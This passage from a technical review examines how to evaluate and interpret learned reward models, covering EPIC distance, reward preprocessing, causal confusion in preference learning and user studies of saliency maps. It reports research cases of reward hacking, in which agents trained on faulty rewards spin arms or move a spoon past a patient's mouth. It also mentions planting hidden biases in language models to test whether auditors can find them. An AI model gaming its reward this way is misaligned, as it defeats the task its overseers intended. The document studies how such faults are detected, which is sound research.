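in true return. $K$ measures how well the sampled transitions cover those that the optimal policies encounter, and it is at least 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the distance is at least 1,600 times the size of the reward, so the guarantee says little unless the distance is tiny.

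In practice, the distance was more informative than the bound. Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in a maze where a moving point must get round a wall to reach a goal. They then moved the wall and trained new agents on the same learned rewards. Two of the reward models came from AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), which learns a reward from demonstrations while training a policy to imitate them. The researchers also designed a reward called Mirage to make the method fail. It matches the true reward except near a distant spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal.

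| Reward | EPIC distance, random play | EPIC distance, random and expert play | True return after the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00004 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −29.1 |

Apart from Mirage, the rewards with small distances trained good agents and those with large distances trained bad ones. Mirage had the smallest distance of any incorrect reward under random play, because random play rarely reached the spot where it was wrong. Adding expert play to the sample revealed the error. A saliency researcher who maps only a few observations could also miss where a reward is wrong.

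*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) says that the three changes that don't affect EPIC distance, which are scale, shift and shaping, all preserve the policy. This is true of shift if play never ends, as EPIC's theory assumes. But Atari games end, so two rewards that differ by +1 per step could have an EPIC distance of 0 and still train agents that behave quite differently.

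Another weakness of the standard form is that it pairs random states that often could never follow each other in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC therefore evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its outputs may be inaccurate.

EPIC has a different problem with the Atari models. When a reward depends only on $s'$, EPIC's correction terms reduce to subtracting the reward's average, so it measures only the correlation between the two models' outputs. It would not remove shaping hidden in the overlapping frames, and it could report a large distance between two rewards that are equivalent in the actual game.

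EPIC also needs a reference reward to compare with. Michaud and colleagues object that people use reward learning when they can't write down the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest either training a stand-in reward on a large set of human data or comparing many learned models and trusting the largest cluster. Clustering seems risky when the models share training data, because they may all learn the same shortcut. For example, several Seaquest models trained with the score visible might agree almost perfectly while all depending on the score display.

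### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Jenner and Gleave use a method that does not need the true reward. Many rewards are equivalent to the learned reward $r$, so they search for one that is easy to read and plot it instead of $r$. This simplified reward $r'$ is $r$ plus a shaping term, and they adjust the term's potential to minimise a proxy for how hard $r'$ is to read. The method needs only the outputs of $r$, so it works with any kind of reward model.

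Jenner and Gleave tried two types of cost function. The sparsity cost is the average of $|r'|$ or $\log(1+|r'|)$ over many transitions, which favours rewards that are close to zero nearly everywhere. The smoothness cost applies the same functions to the difference between consecutive rewards, which favours a curve with a visible trend. Neither captures everything that makes a reward readable, so Jenner and Gleave suggest producing several versions and letting the user choose.

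Their first environment was a 10 by 10 gridworld, small enough for them to plot every possible transition. One reward gave 1 at a goal square, and another favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They obscured these rewards with three kinds of shaping, one of them random, and each time the method recovered a reward close to the original. It should do the same for the paddle example, where the potential $-c\,p$ cancels the shaping and leaves a reward that is zero except when a brick breaks.

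The results for learned rewards were much weaker. In the gridworld, a model trained on preference comparisons still looked very noisy after preprocessing, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. A model trained with AIRL was further from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference. Jenner and Gleave conclude that neither model had learned a shaped version of the true reward.

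In the second environment, a standard control task called mountain car, they plotted the reward over five episodes of expert play. Preprocessing made the learned rewards much simpler, especially for a model trained on preferences from a heavily shaped reward. Some noise remained, which they think probably reflects the model's actual errors. To support this, they preprocessed shaped versions of the true reward. For two simple potentials, the method recovered the true reward up to a constant. For a more complex one, it only simplified the reward, so leftover structure can also mean that the search failed to find the best potential.

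The theorem behind preprocessing covers optimal policies, not the ones that training finds. Shaping can make learning easier or harder, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version. Jenner and Gleave add that their notion of equivalence can also be too narrow, because more rewards are interchangeable if the environment will never change. Suppose an action leads to either of two screens with equal probability. A reward of 1 on both screens has the same average as a reward of 2 on one and 0 on the other, but only the second reward depends on which screen appears. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs standard forms that remove both this difference and shaping. These forms would be misleading if the probabilities changed. If the screen with the reward of 2 appeared 90%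 of the time, the averages would be 1 and 1.8.

Wehner and colleagues group preprocessing with decision trees and other simplified rewards, and warn that these can hurt performance. The criticism seems fair when a tree replaces a network, but less fair for preprocessing, because an agent can still train on the original reward while people look at the simplified one.

Jenner and Gleave plotted rewards, not saliency maps, and neither of their environments used images as input. For gradient maps, they suggest making the gradients sparse instead of the rewards. It is unclear whether anyone has since tried this, or any other preprocessing, on the reward for an image-based game. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites only their paper when it describes the approach.

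An Atari version would need a potential network that takes whole screens as input, and it would have to account for the frames that consecutive observations share. Two consecutive observations contain five distinct frames, three of which appear in both. If the researcher treated the two stacks as separate inputs, the shaping from the paddle example would cancel in the reward but still show up in the map, once in each stack. Computing one derivative for each of the five frames would remove it from the map too.

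## Preference-trained reward models misled by irrelevant features

A reward model can be accurate on its test data and still rank bad policies above good ones. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this in three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their models ranked more than 90% of held-out comparisons correctly, but agents trained on them learned to spin an arm in circles or push a spoon past a patient's mouth.

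One cause of reward misidentification is causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour, much as a Seaquest model relied on the score display.

### Accurate rankings, failing robots

In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot carries food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The reward models took in a list of named measurements instead of a picture. The true reward for Reacher is

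$$r = -\|p_{\text{fingertip}} - p_{\text{target}}\| - \|a\|^2$$

where $p$ stands for position and $a$ for the torques applied at the joints. The model received the five numbers that this formula needs and eight that it doesn't: the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the target's coordinates, and the speeds at which the joints turn.

To generate comparisons, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward and recorded it taking random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. They compared every pair among 324 recordings, 52,326 pairs in total, and labelled the recording with the higher true return as the better one, so the labels contained no mistakes. Another 60 recordings supplied 1,770 test pairs. The researchers then trained agents for a million steps on either the learned or the true reward.

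| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned return, trained on learned reward | Learned return, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that, in every task, the agent trained on the learned reward collected more of that reward than the successful agent did. The reward model itself therefore ranked the wrong behaviour higher, which rules out poor policy training as the main explanation.

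The problem didn't show up in test accuracy because the test pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs. More data didn't reliably help. In Reacher, going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the agents' average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In Feeding, the same increase raised the success rate from 6% to 60%. With 7,140 pairs or more, reward models for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, roughly matched the true reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

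### Three kinds of fault

The Reacher model relied on irrelevant inputs. In the recordings, high joint speeds were weakly correlated with high reward, and the model learned to reward speed slightly. The agent folded its arm and spun. Performance improved drastically when the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs.

Removing the irrelevant features didn't help in Feeding, because the main fault there involved an input that did matter. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis, negative in front of the face and positive behind the head. A correct reward contains something like $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. The model learned something closer to $d$. The two are identical while $d$ is negative, and in most recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front. But at $d = 0.1$, the correct term is −0.1 and the learned one is +0.1, so the robot gets more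 reward for moving past the mouth.

In another Feeding experiment, the researchers left out inputs the true reward depends on, including where the food was. An agent trained on the resulting reward model brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same inputs missing. A saliency map is of limited use for detecting this fault because it can't highlight an input the model never receives.

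### What the gradient maps revealed

Tien and colleagues interpreted the faulty rewards with gradient saliency, following Michaud and colleagues, and with two measures of how the learned reward behaved outside its training data. For each map, they recorded one run of the trained agent and computed the signed gradients at every time step. A second chart showed how much each input varied during the run.

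The Reacher map had only a slight positive gradient for the joint speeds, but this mattered because the speeds varied enormously while the arm was spinning, as the second chart showed. The map also had the wrong sign for one part of the distance to the target, and it showed a reward instead of a penalty for torque at one joint. In Feeding, the gradient for $d$ stayed positive throughout, whereas a correct reward's gradient would have turned negative behind the head.

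These maps explain the failures well, but people could probably have discovered the failures without them. The maps were made from recordings of agents that had already trained on the faulty reward, and anyone watching those recordings could see the arm spin.

A map drawn earlier, on the expert's recordings, would have been more useful as a warning but harder to read. The slight gradient for joint speed would have looked unimportant next to ordinary speeds. In Feeding, a recording approaching from the front would have given the same gradient for $d$ under the correct and the faulty reward, so even an expert reader couldn't have told the two rewards apart. The reward for torque might have been noticeable, but only to someone who already knew that the task penalises it. These maps are much easier to check than a patch of pixels in an Atari game because their inputs have names.

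### How optimisation makes the problem worse

Suppose an arm's progress towards a target is $x$, between 0 and 1, and its joint speed is $z$. The true reward is $x$. In every recording, better runs are also faster, so that $z = x$. A model learns

$$\hat r = 0.8x + 0.2z$$

This equals the true reward on all the recordings, so the model ranks every pair correctly. Any two weights that add up to 1 would do the same, and the training loss doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the arm can also spin on the spot, which it does in none of the recordings.

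| Behaviour | Progress $x$ | Speed $z$ | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak recording | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Best recording | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spinning | 0 | 20 | 0 | 4 |

The gradient map is the same in all three rows, with 0.8 for progress and 0.2 for speed. A viewer would conclude that the model mostly rewards progress, which is true of the recordings. An occlusion test, which sets one input at a time to zero, gives 0.8 for progress and 0.2 for speed on the best recording, but 0 and 4 on the spinning arm. To run the test on the spinning arm, someone would first have to think of spinning or train an agent that does it.

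Training leads to the spinning arm step by step:

1. The agent tries different actions and repeats those that raise the learned reward, so it makes more progress and moves faster.
2. Progress can't go above 1, but speed can keep rising, so any further gain has to come from speed.
3. At a speed above 5, spinning without any progress earns more than the best recording did, and the agent gives up the task.
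4. The agent now spends its time in states that no comparison covered, so nothing in the training data has corrected the model's output there.

A real network isn't linear, so its gradients can also change when the agent reaches states unlike those in training, and a map computed on training observations can't show that change.

Tien and colleagues measured the drift by training a classifier to distinguish the reward model's training data from the agent's behaviour, then using it to estimate the KL divergence between the two. A larger divergence means the distributions differ more. In Itch Scratching, the divergence was 18.7 with the irrelevant inputs and 8.6 without them. In Feeding, it was 4.7 with them and 7.0 without, so more drift doesn't always mean a worse reward.

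As with the Mirage reward, EPIC distances for Feeding models trained with and without simulated labelling errors depended on which states the comparison covered. On the training data, the model trained with errors was closer to the true reward (0.136 against 0.165), but on the data from policy training it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

The obvious remedies did not work well. Penalising the agent for leaving the training data made performance worse, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too. After 50 rounds of collecting new comparisons from the latest agent and retraining, test error was still low and performance was still poor. This experiment was preliminary, and better-chosen comparisons might help more. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) instead adds a stated reason to each comparison, and reports significantly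 less causal confusion than existing methods.

### Training a new agent on a fixed reward

When a reward model and an agent learn together, the agent can perform well even if the final reward model is bad, because it may have learned useful behaviour from earlier versions of the reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested the final reward model by freezing it and training a new agent on it from scratch.

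One HalfCheetah experiment varied how long the original agent trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. Each setting produced ten learned rewards, and five new agents were trained on each reward. Training the original agents longer improved their performance but made the new agents worse.

The researchers suggest that the comparisons explain this result. With 8 million steps, most of the clips showed good running, so the model received little information about how to get from poor running to good running. A new agent needs this information because it starts with random movements.

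A gridworld called "stay inside" shows the problem more clearly. A wall with a gap two squares wide divides the 20-by-20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original agents mostly stayed inside, which left few comparisons from outside, and single networks wrongly gave high rewards to some outside squares. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

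When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. Averaging helps because the networks tend to make different mistakes in states without data. If one network assigns a square a false reward of 10 and the other four assign it 0, the average is only 2.

McKinney and colleagues found the false rewards by plotting the predicted reward for all 400 squares. An Atari game has too many screens for this. Saliency maps of the original agent's observations would not have shown the problem, because that agent rarely went outside. Such maps should at least include observations from a new agent early in its training.

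The effect doesn't appear in every environment. In a simpler 10 by 10 gridworld, training the original agent for longer did not make new agents perform worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the retraining test on corrected reward functions for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management, and the new agents were close to optimal in all three. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran for far more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward.

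### Can people find a shortcut they don't know about?

Tien and colleagues knew the true reward when they read their maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what the shortcut is. They used image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. In each training set, they marked all the images of one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

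They tested whether each classifier used the shortcut by adding it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

For hand X-rays with the tag, gradient maps of the shortcut model had a visual similarity score of 0.65 (moderate) to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For X-rays with the blurred background, the score fell to 0.21 (weak). A person looking for the tag could therefore find it in the maps, but the maps were little help in detecting the blur.

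False alarms were a serious problem. Maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, still had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal tag map. For dog breeds, maps of the normal models scored 0.76, higher than the 0.71 for the shortcut models. A bright tag was therefore poor evidence that the classifier used the tag, and the same caution applies to a bright score display on a reward model's map.

When the images contained no tag, the gradient maps of shortcut and normal models were only weakly similar (0.37). But someone checking a single model has no normal version to compare it with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts.

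The researchers also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The participants were in two groups, only one of which knew about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
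|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, an averaged gradient map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who saw named concepts and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the shortcut model. Uninformed users rated it 3 with gradient maps and 4 without them, a difference that the paper marks as statistically significant. But 3 is a neutral rating, so the maps may not stop people from using a faulty model.

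Even a map that highlights an irrelevant feature may not be enough to make people reject the model relying on it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo, and its maps highlighted the backgrounds. They also asked 54 people to rate dog-breed classifiers using such maps. When a classifier relied on a shortcut, most of them said the map didn't highlight the part of the image they expected. Even so, the median ratings were 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, and some people still recommended the model.

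### Tests on reward models since 2025

There seems to be no blinded test of this kind for reward models. The closest recent work concerns reward models that score written answers.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe what a reward model prefers, without a fixed list of possible biases. To test a description, they added the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The description passed if the first change raised the reward and the second lowered it. For one reward model, 32.3% of descriptions passed before the language model learned from these tests, and 48.4% afterwards. Some failures may come from rewrites that also changed other things. The test doesn't measure whether a person would notice a hidden fault.

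*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) found a probable shortcut without using explanations. A reward model was trained to pick the odd one out of five foods, four of which always came from the same category, such as fruit. On new categories it often did no better than chance (20%), probably because it had learned "not fruit" instead of "different from the others". Changing the category exposed the problem directly, but the researchers first had to suspect what the model might have learned.

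Other studies plant a bias in a language model and measure whether an automated investigator can find it. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the success of investigators without access to the model's internals correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily the model described its bias. A reward model that outputs only a number cannot describe its bias. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours vary with the training method and may not transfer to faults that arise naturally. The reward model's reliance on joint speeds in Reacher was a natural fault, since nobody had planted it and the speeds were only slightly correlated with reward in the training data.

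## Planted hints in Pong and what viewers learn from maps

The best evidence that saliency maps help people find faults comes from game-playing agents. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents that could play Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout by reading a hint printed on the screen. Saliency maps exposed the agents' use of the hint in all three games, and the Breakout maps changed what a group of students thought of the agents. These maps explain policies and value estimates, not reward models, so the results apply only to reward faults that would look similar on a map.

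### How the hint worked

For each game, the researchers started with a strong agent, the expert. On each frame, they encoded the expert's most probable action in a few pixels at the top of the screen, with one pixel lit and the others dark. In a game with four actions, the hint for the third would be 0, 0, 1, 0. They then trained a new agent to predict the expert's actions from these frames. It could do this very well using only the hint.

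Control agents trained the same way, except that their hint pixels had random values, so they had to learn from the ball, the paddles or the aliens. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above the human baseline. The researchers couldn't tell the hint agents from the controls by watching them play, which makes sense because both were copying the same expert. Without the hints, the hint agents would presumably have played badly.

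The maps showed a clear difference in every game. The controls make this a fairly convincing test, because their screens had the same kind of pixels in the same place. If the blur method just favoured small bright spots, it would have highlighted the random hints too. But the controls had seen random hints throughout training and had an incentive to learn to ignore them. A sound model that had never seen such a marking might react to it, and its map could then raise a false alarm. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Greydanus and colleagues call the example "contrived" and say they designed it partly to check whether the maps reflect what the agents use.

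### What the students concluded

The researchers surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University, using Breakout rather than Pong. The students first watched videos of a hint agent and a control agent without maps, then the same videos with maps. After each pair of videos, they answered multiple-choice questions, including which agent had the more robust strategy. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of students.

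| Shown | Chose the hint agent | Chose the control agent | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| Videos with maps | 8 | 18 | 5 |

Students also had to say what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Without maps, 21 students said the hint agent used the ball, while with maps, 21 said it used the hint pixels. Some still chose the ball with maps, because in some frames the map highlighted both.

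This is an improvement, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Of the 26 students who picked an agent after seeing the maps, 18 were right, and guessing would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The students also answered the same question twice, and may have taken the new highlighting as a cue to change their answer. A second group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much this mattered.

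Twenty-one students identified the hint pixels, but only 18 chose the control agent, so at least three who identified the pixels did not choose the control. Knowing what an agent looks at doesn't always lead people to see it as a weakness.

### Diagnosing weak agents

Greydanus and colleagues also drew maps of agents that played badly without a planted fault. In Ms Pacman, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors, which change appearance as the player eats the dots, as a substitute for the player's position. These agents didn't track the ghosts, so they couldn't avoid them. This led the researchers to examine the game's reward, and they noticed that an agent caught by a ghost receives 0. A person understands that getting caught is bad, but the agent has to learn this from the points it fails to score later.

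In Frostbite, where the player leaps between platforms, the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the next platform. In Enduro, it highlighted the distant mountains instead of the car ahead. According to the paper, these flaws would be "difficult or impossible" to understand without saliency.

That seems too strong for Ms Pacman. Anyone watching the agent could see it run into ghosts, and the reward is easy to check without a map. The maps prompted a useful question, but the explanations for the bad play remain guesses. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* found that only 3 of 46 claims drawn from saliency maps of agents had additional or more direct experimental evidence.

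A Pong agent from the same study beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While it lined up this shot, its map highlighted little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and had overfitted to this one opponent. But the network had a memory, and the method blurred only the current frame. The network may have retained the ball's position from earlier frames, in which case the lack of highlighting on the ball is little evidence of whether the agent could beat a different opponent.

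### Understanding a whole strategy

Saliency maps have done less well when people had to work out how an agent makes decisions. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues studied this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), using 124 participants with no AI training. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent has to attack something in one of four quadrants. Participants saw 14 of its decisions with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither.

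Reward bars show how many points of each type the agent expects from each possible action, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. They are a value estimate split by point type, not the output of a learned reward model. The saliency maps came from changing meaningful properties of the game, such as by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy.

Afterwards, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), but saliency maps did not (p = 0.086, above the usual 0.05 threshold).

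The agent also had a fault that arose in training. Its value estimates included large penalties for harming friendly units, even for many actions that attacked enemies. It had learned them while still trying random actions, some of which hit friendly units. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the reward bars. A saliency map was unlikely to reveal it, because a friendly fort can be bright whether the agent expects a reasonable penalty or an exaggerated one. The maps were more useful for noticing that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen maps.

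Having both explanations sometimes made the task harder. Participants had to predict each move before seeing its explanation. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Some people in the group with both had tried to take everything into account, while those in the control group used simpler reasoning. The group with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

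Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, came closer to asking whether people can recognise a reward. They trained three Ms Pacman agents on different rewards. One received the normal game score, another received reward only for eating power pills, and the third lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost ate it. The third agent learned to avoid ghosts more strongly, which fits the earlier suspicion that the game's own reward gives agents too little incentive to do so.

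The researchers showed 133 people short video summaries of the agents and asked them to choose up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. Some summaries contained randomly sampled moments of play, and others contained moments when the agent's choice of action made a big difference to its expected reward. Half the participants saw the videos with saliency maps overlaid. The table shows the average scores for choosing the right objects.

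| Moments in the summary | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly sampled | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Chosen for importance | 2.5 | 2.55 |

Choosing better moments raised scores significantly, with or without maps. Adding maps did not raise them significantly, and with randomly sampled moments the average score fell by half when maps were added. The researchers tested only for the improvement they had predicted, but the drop suggests that maps of uninformative moments may confuse people.

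Two other results were slightly encouraging. When shown important moments, people who saw maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies (2.13 against 1.50, p = 0.088). When people saw randomly sampled moments and judged which of two agents played better, maps raised the share of correct answers from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062). But the study ran nine tests of the maps' effects, so one or two results like these could easily be due to chance.

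In a later summary with the same title, Huber, Weitz and colleagues suggest reasons the maps didn't help more. Highlights that move in a video are hard to follow, and participants weren't used to reading them. An agent's map is also harder to interpret than an image classifier's, because the viewer has to work out how the highlighted object affects later play. One participant didn't know whether to prefer an AI that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area. The maps helped people see that an agent relied on Pacman's position, but the selected moments were more useful for seeing what it was trying to get, which is mostly what someone inspecting a reward needs to know.

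In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) replaced the maps with reward bars because users had found the maps hard to interpret correctly. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) compare the results of similar tasks, in which participants reached 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps and 60% with reward bars. The comparison is rough because the studies used different participants and agents.

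### Why the hint was easy to find

The hint agents relied on a small, fixed patch of pixels unrelated to the game. Any use of those pixels was suspicious, so a viewer didn't need to know how the network used them. A highlighted ghost in Ms Pacman is much harder to judge, because a good agent should respond to ghosts too, and the map doesn't show whether the agent responds in the right way.

The students could also compare the hint agent with a control agent that played the same game equally well. They only had to notice that one map was bright over the dots and the other wasn't. The people asked to describe a Pacman agent's strategy couldn't make this kind of comparison because they looked at one agent at a time.

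An easy task can also make maps look more useful than they are. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants could match saliency maps to the Pacman scenes they came from. This shows that the maps contain recognisable objects, but people could match them without understanding anything about the agent's decisions. Huber, Weitz and colleagues interpret the study as showing that maps gave people no clear advantage in predicting the agent's next move.

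### Which reward faults look like a hint

Some faults in reward models would stand out in the same way, but many wouldn't. The table applies this distinction to known or suspected faults in the reward models from earlier sections.

| What the model rewards or relies on | What a map highlights | Does the location give the fault away? |
|---|---|---|
| The Seaquest score display | The digits | Yes |
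| The Enduro odometer (suspected) | Part of the dashboard | Yes |
| Long rallies in Pong | The ball and paddles | No, a correct model would also use them |
| A missing goal in the gridworld | The goal, when one is visible | No, a correct model would also use it |
| A spoon moving past the patient's mouth | The spoon's position | No, a correct model would also use it |
| The second level's colours in Q\*bert (suspected) | Tiles across the board | No, the tiles also show real progress |

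Maps therefore seem best suited to finding leaks, where part of the screen reveals the reward but isn't part of the task. They are most useful for leaks that nobody thought to mask, such as the odometer.

In the other cases, the model responds to the right object in the wrong way. More training in reading heat maps wouldn't help viewers much, because a single unsigned map doesn't show how the model uses an object.

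Researchers can give viewers of a reward model something like the control agent. A researcher who suspects that the model uses the odometer could train a second model on the same clips, with the odometer reading replaced by random numbers. If only the original model's map were bright there, that model would probably be using the reading. This works only when someone already suspects a particular region. Otherwise, the maps of two reward models may differ only because of potential shaping, or agree because both models learned the same shortcut.

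### User studies from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have run a user study of saliency maps for reward models, although a paper on another topic could include one. Wehner and colleagues used a neural network in place of a person to evaluate their explanations of learned rewards.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports a user study in which 65 graduate students with computer vision experience each rated 60 maps of image classifiers. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. These ratings measure how convincing a map is, but a convincing map of a faulty model could do harm. The hint experiment used a better measure because its question about the agents had a right answer.

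*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) also tested people's accuracy, in this case at identifying what had caused an agent to fail. It randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not. The explanations came from a model of the agent's environment, not from saliency maps.

Two studies of robots that learn rewards from people test whether an explanation helps people both understand a reward and repair it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot explains which named feature its reward is missing, such as the distance to a person or a laptop, and participants respond with demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants say which of the robot's movements they prefer. Both studies measure how well the reward learned from these responses recovers the true one.

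A similar study of saliency maps would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train several Seaquest reward models with the score visible and several with it hidden, show people the maps, and ask which models an agent should train on. They should also include some models that reward the right object in the wrong way, since the hint experiment gives no reason to expect that viewers would identify those.

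## Testing saliency claims by changing the game

A saliency map usually doesn't show how a network uses a highlighted object, but an experimenter can find out by changing the object and watching what the network does. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) did this for game-playing agents in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They first looked at how often other researchers had tested their interpretations of saliency maps, then edited two Atari games to test three such interpretations.

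### How researchers had used the maps

Atrey et al. (2020) surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to make claims about what an agent was doing, 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

Two of those three came from the same paper. Its researchers suspected that their Ms Pacman agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet right beside a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, and it kept doing so after they inverted the aliens' formation, so it failed to clear them. In the third case, researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched it play several more games, and it mostly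 died of suffocation. Each check took little more than a small edit or a few extra games.

Atrey and colleagues found three faults in the other claims. Many were subjective, because a saliency method does not define concepts such as "aiming", so each reader decides what counts as aiming. Some were unfalsifiable. One claim, for example, was that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it, and it is unclear what experiment could show that a network misunderstands something. The third fault was that people, who learn games by sorting things into kinds such as balls and enemies, tend to assume that the network has done the same.

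A researcher could make the Seaquest claim testable by claiming instead that the agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies in the same position. They could then swap one for the other and count the shots.

The survey's percentages depend heavily on a few papers. One paper supplied 17 of the 46 claims, and Greydanus and colleagues supplied another 8. An untested claim may still be true. But the survey shows that researchers were publishing explanations of agents' behaviour with little evidence beyond a saliency map and a recording.

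### Changing the pixels and changing the game

An Atari game keeps its state in memory, including the ball's position, the remaining bricks and the score. It uses this state to draw each picture that the network receives. Masking or blurring changes the picture but not the state, so the result may be a picture the game could never draw, such as half a shark or a wall of bricks with one blurred patch.

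Training does little to determine the network's output for such pictures. The change in output therefore combines the effect of losing the object with the network's reaction to a strange image. Suppose covering a brick with a black patch raises the predicted reward by 0.3, the value an occlusion map would show, but deleting the same brick from the game's memory and letting the game redraw the screen raises it by only 0.1. The other 0.2 comes from the patch, perhaps from its edges or from the parts of neighbouring bricks that it covers.

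Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the board across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

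In research on causation, a "fat-hand" intervention is meant to change one thing but accidentally changes others too. Most saliency methods produce distortions. A semantics-preserving change is more useful for testing a claim about a concept because it gives a clear prediction: if the network has learned the concept, its response should stay about the same.

Whether a change to the game preserves a concept or is a fat-hand intervention depends on the claim being tested. Shifting the wall in Breakout sideways keeps a tunnel through the bricks intact, so it preserves the concept of a tunnel. But it also changes the distance between the tunnel and the ball, so it is a fat-hand intervention for a claim about the ball heading towards the tunnel.

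### A claim that can turn out false

The researchers recommend writing every claim in the same form:

{concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

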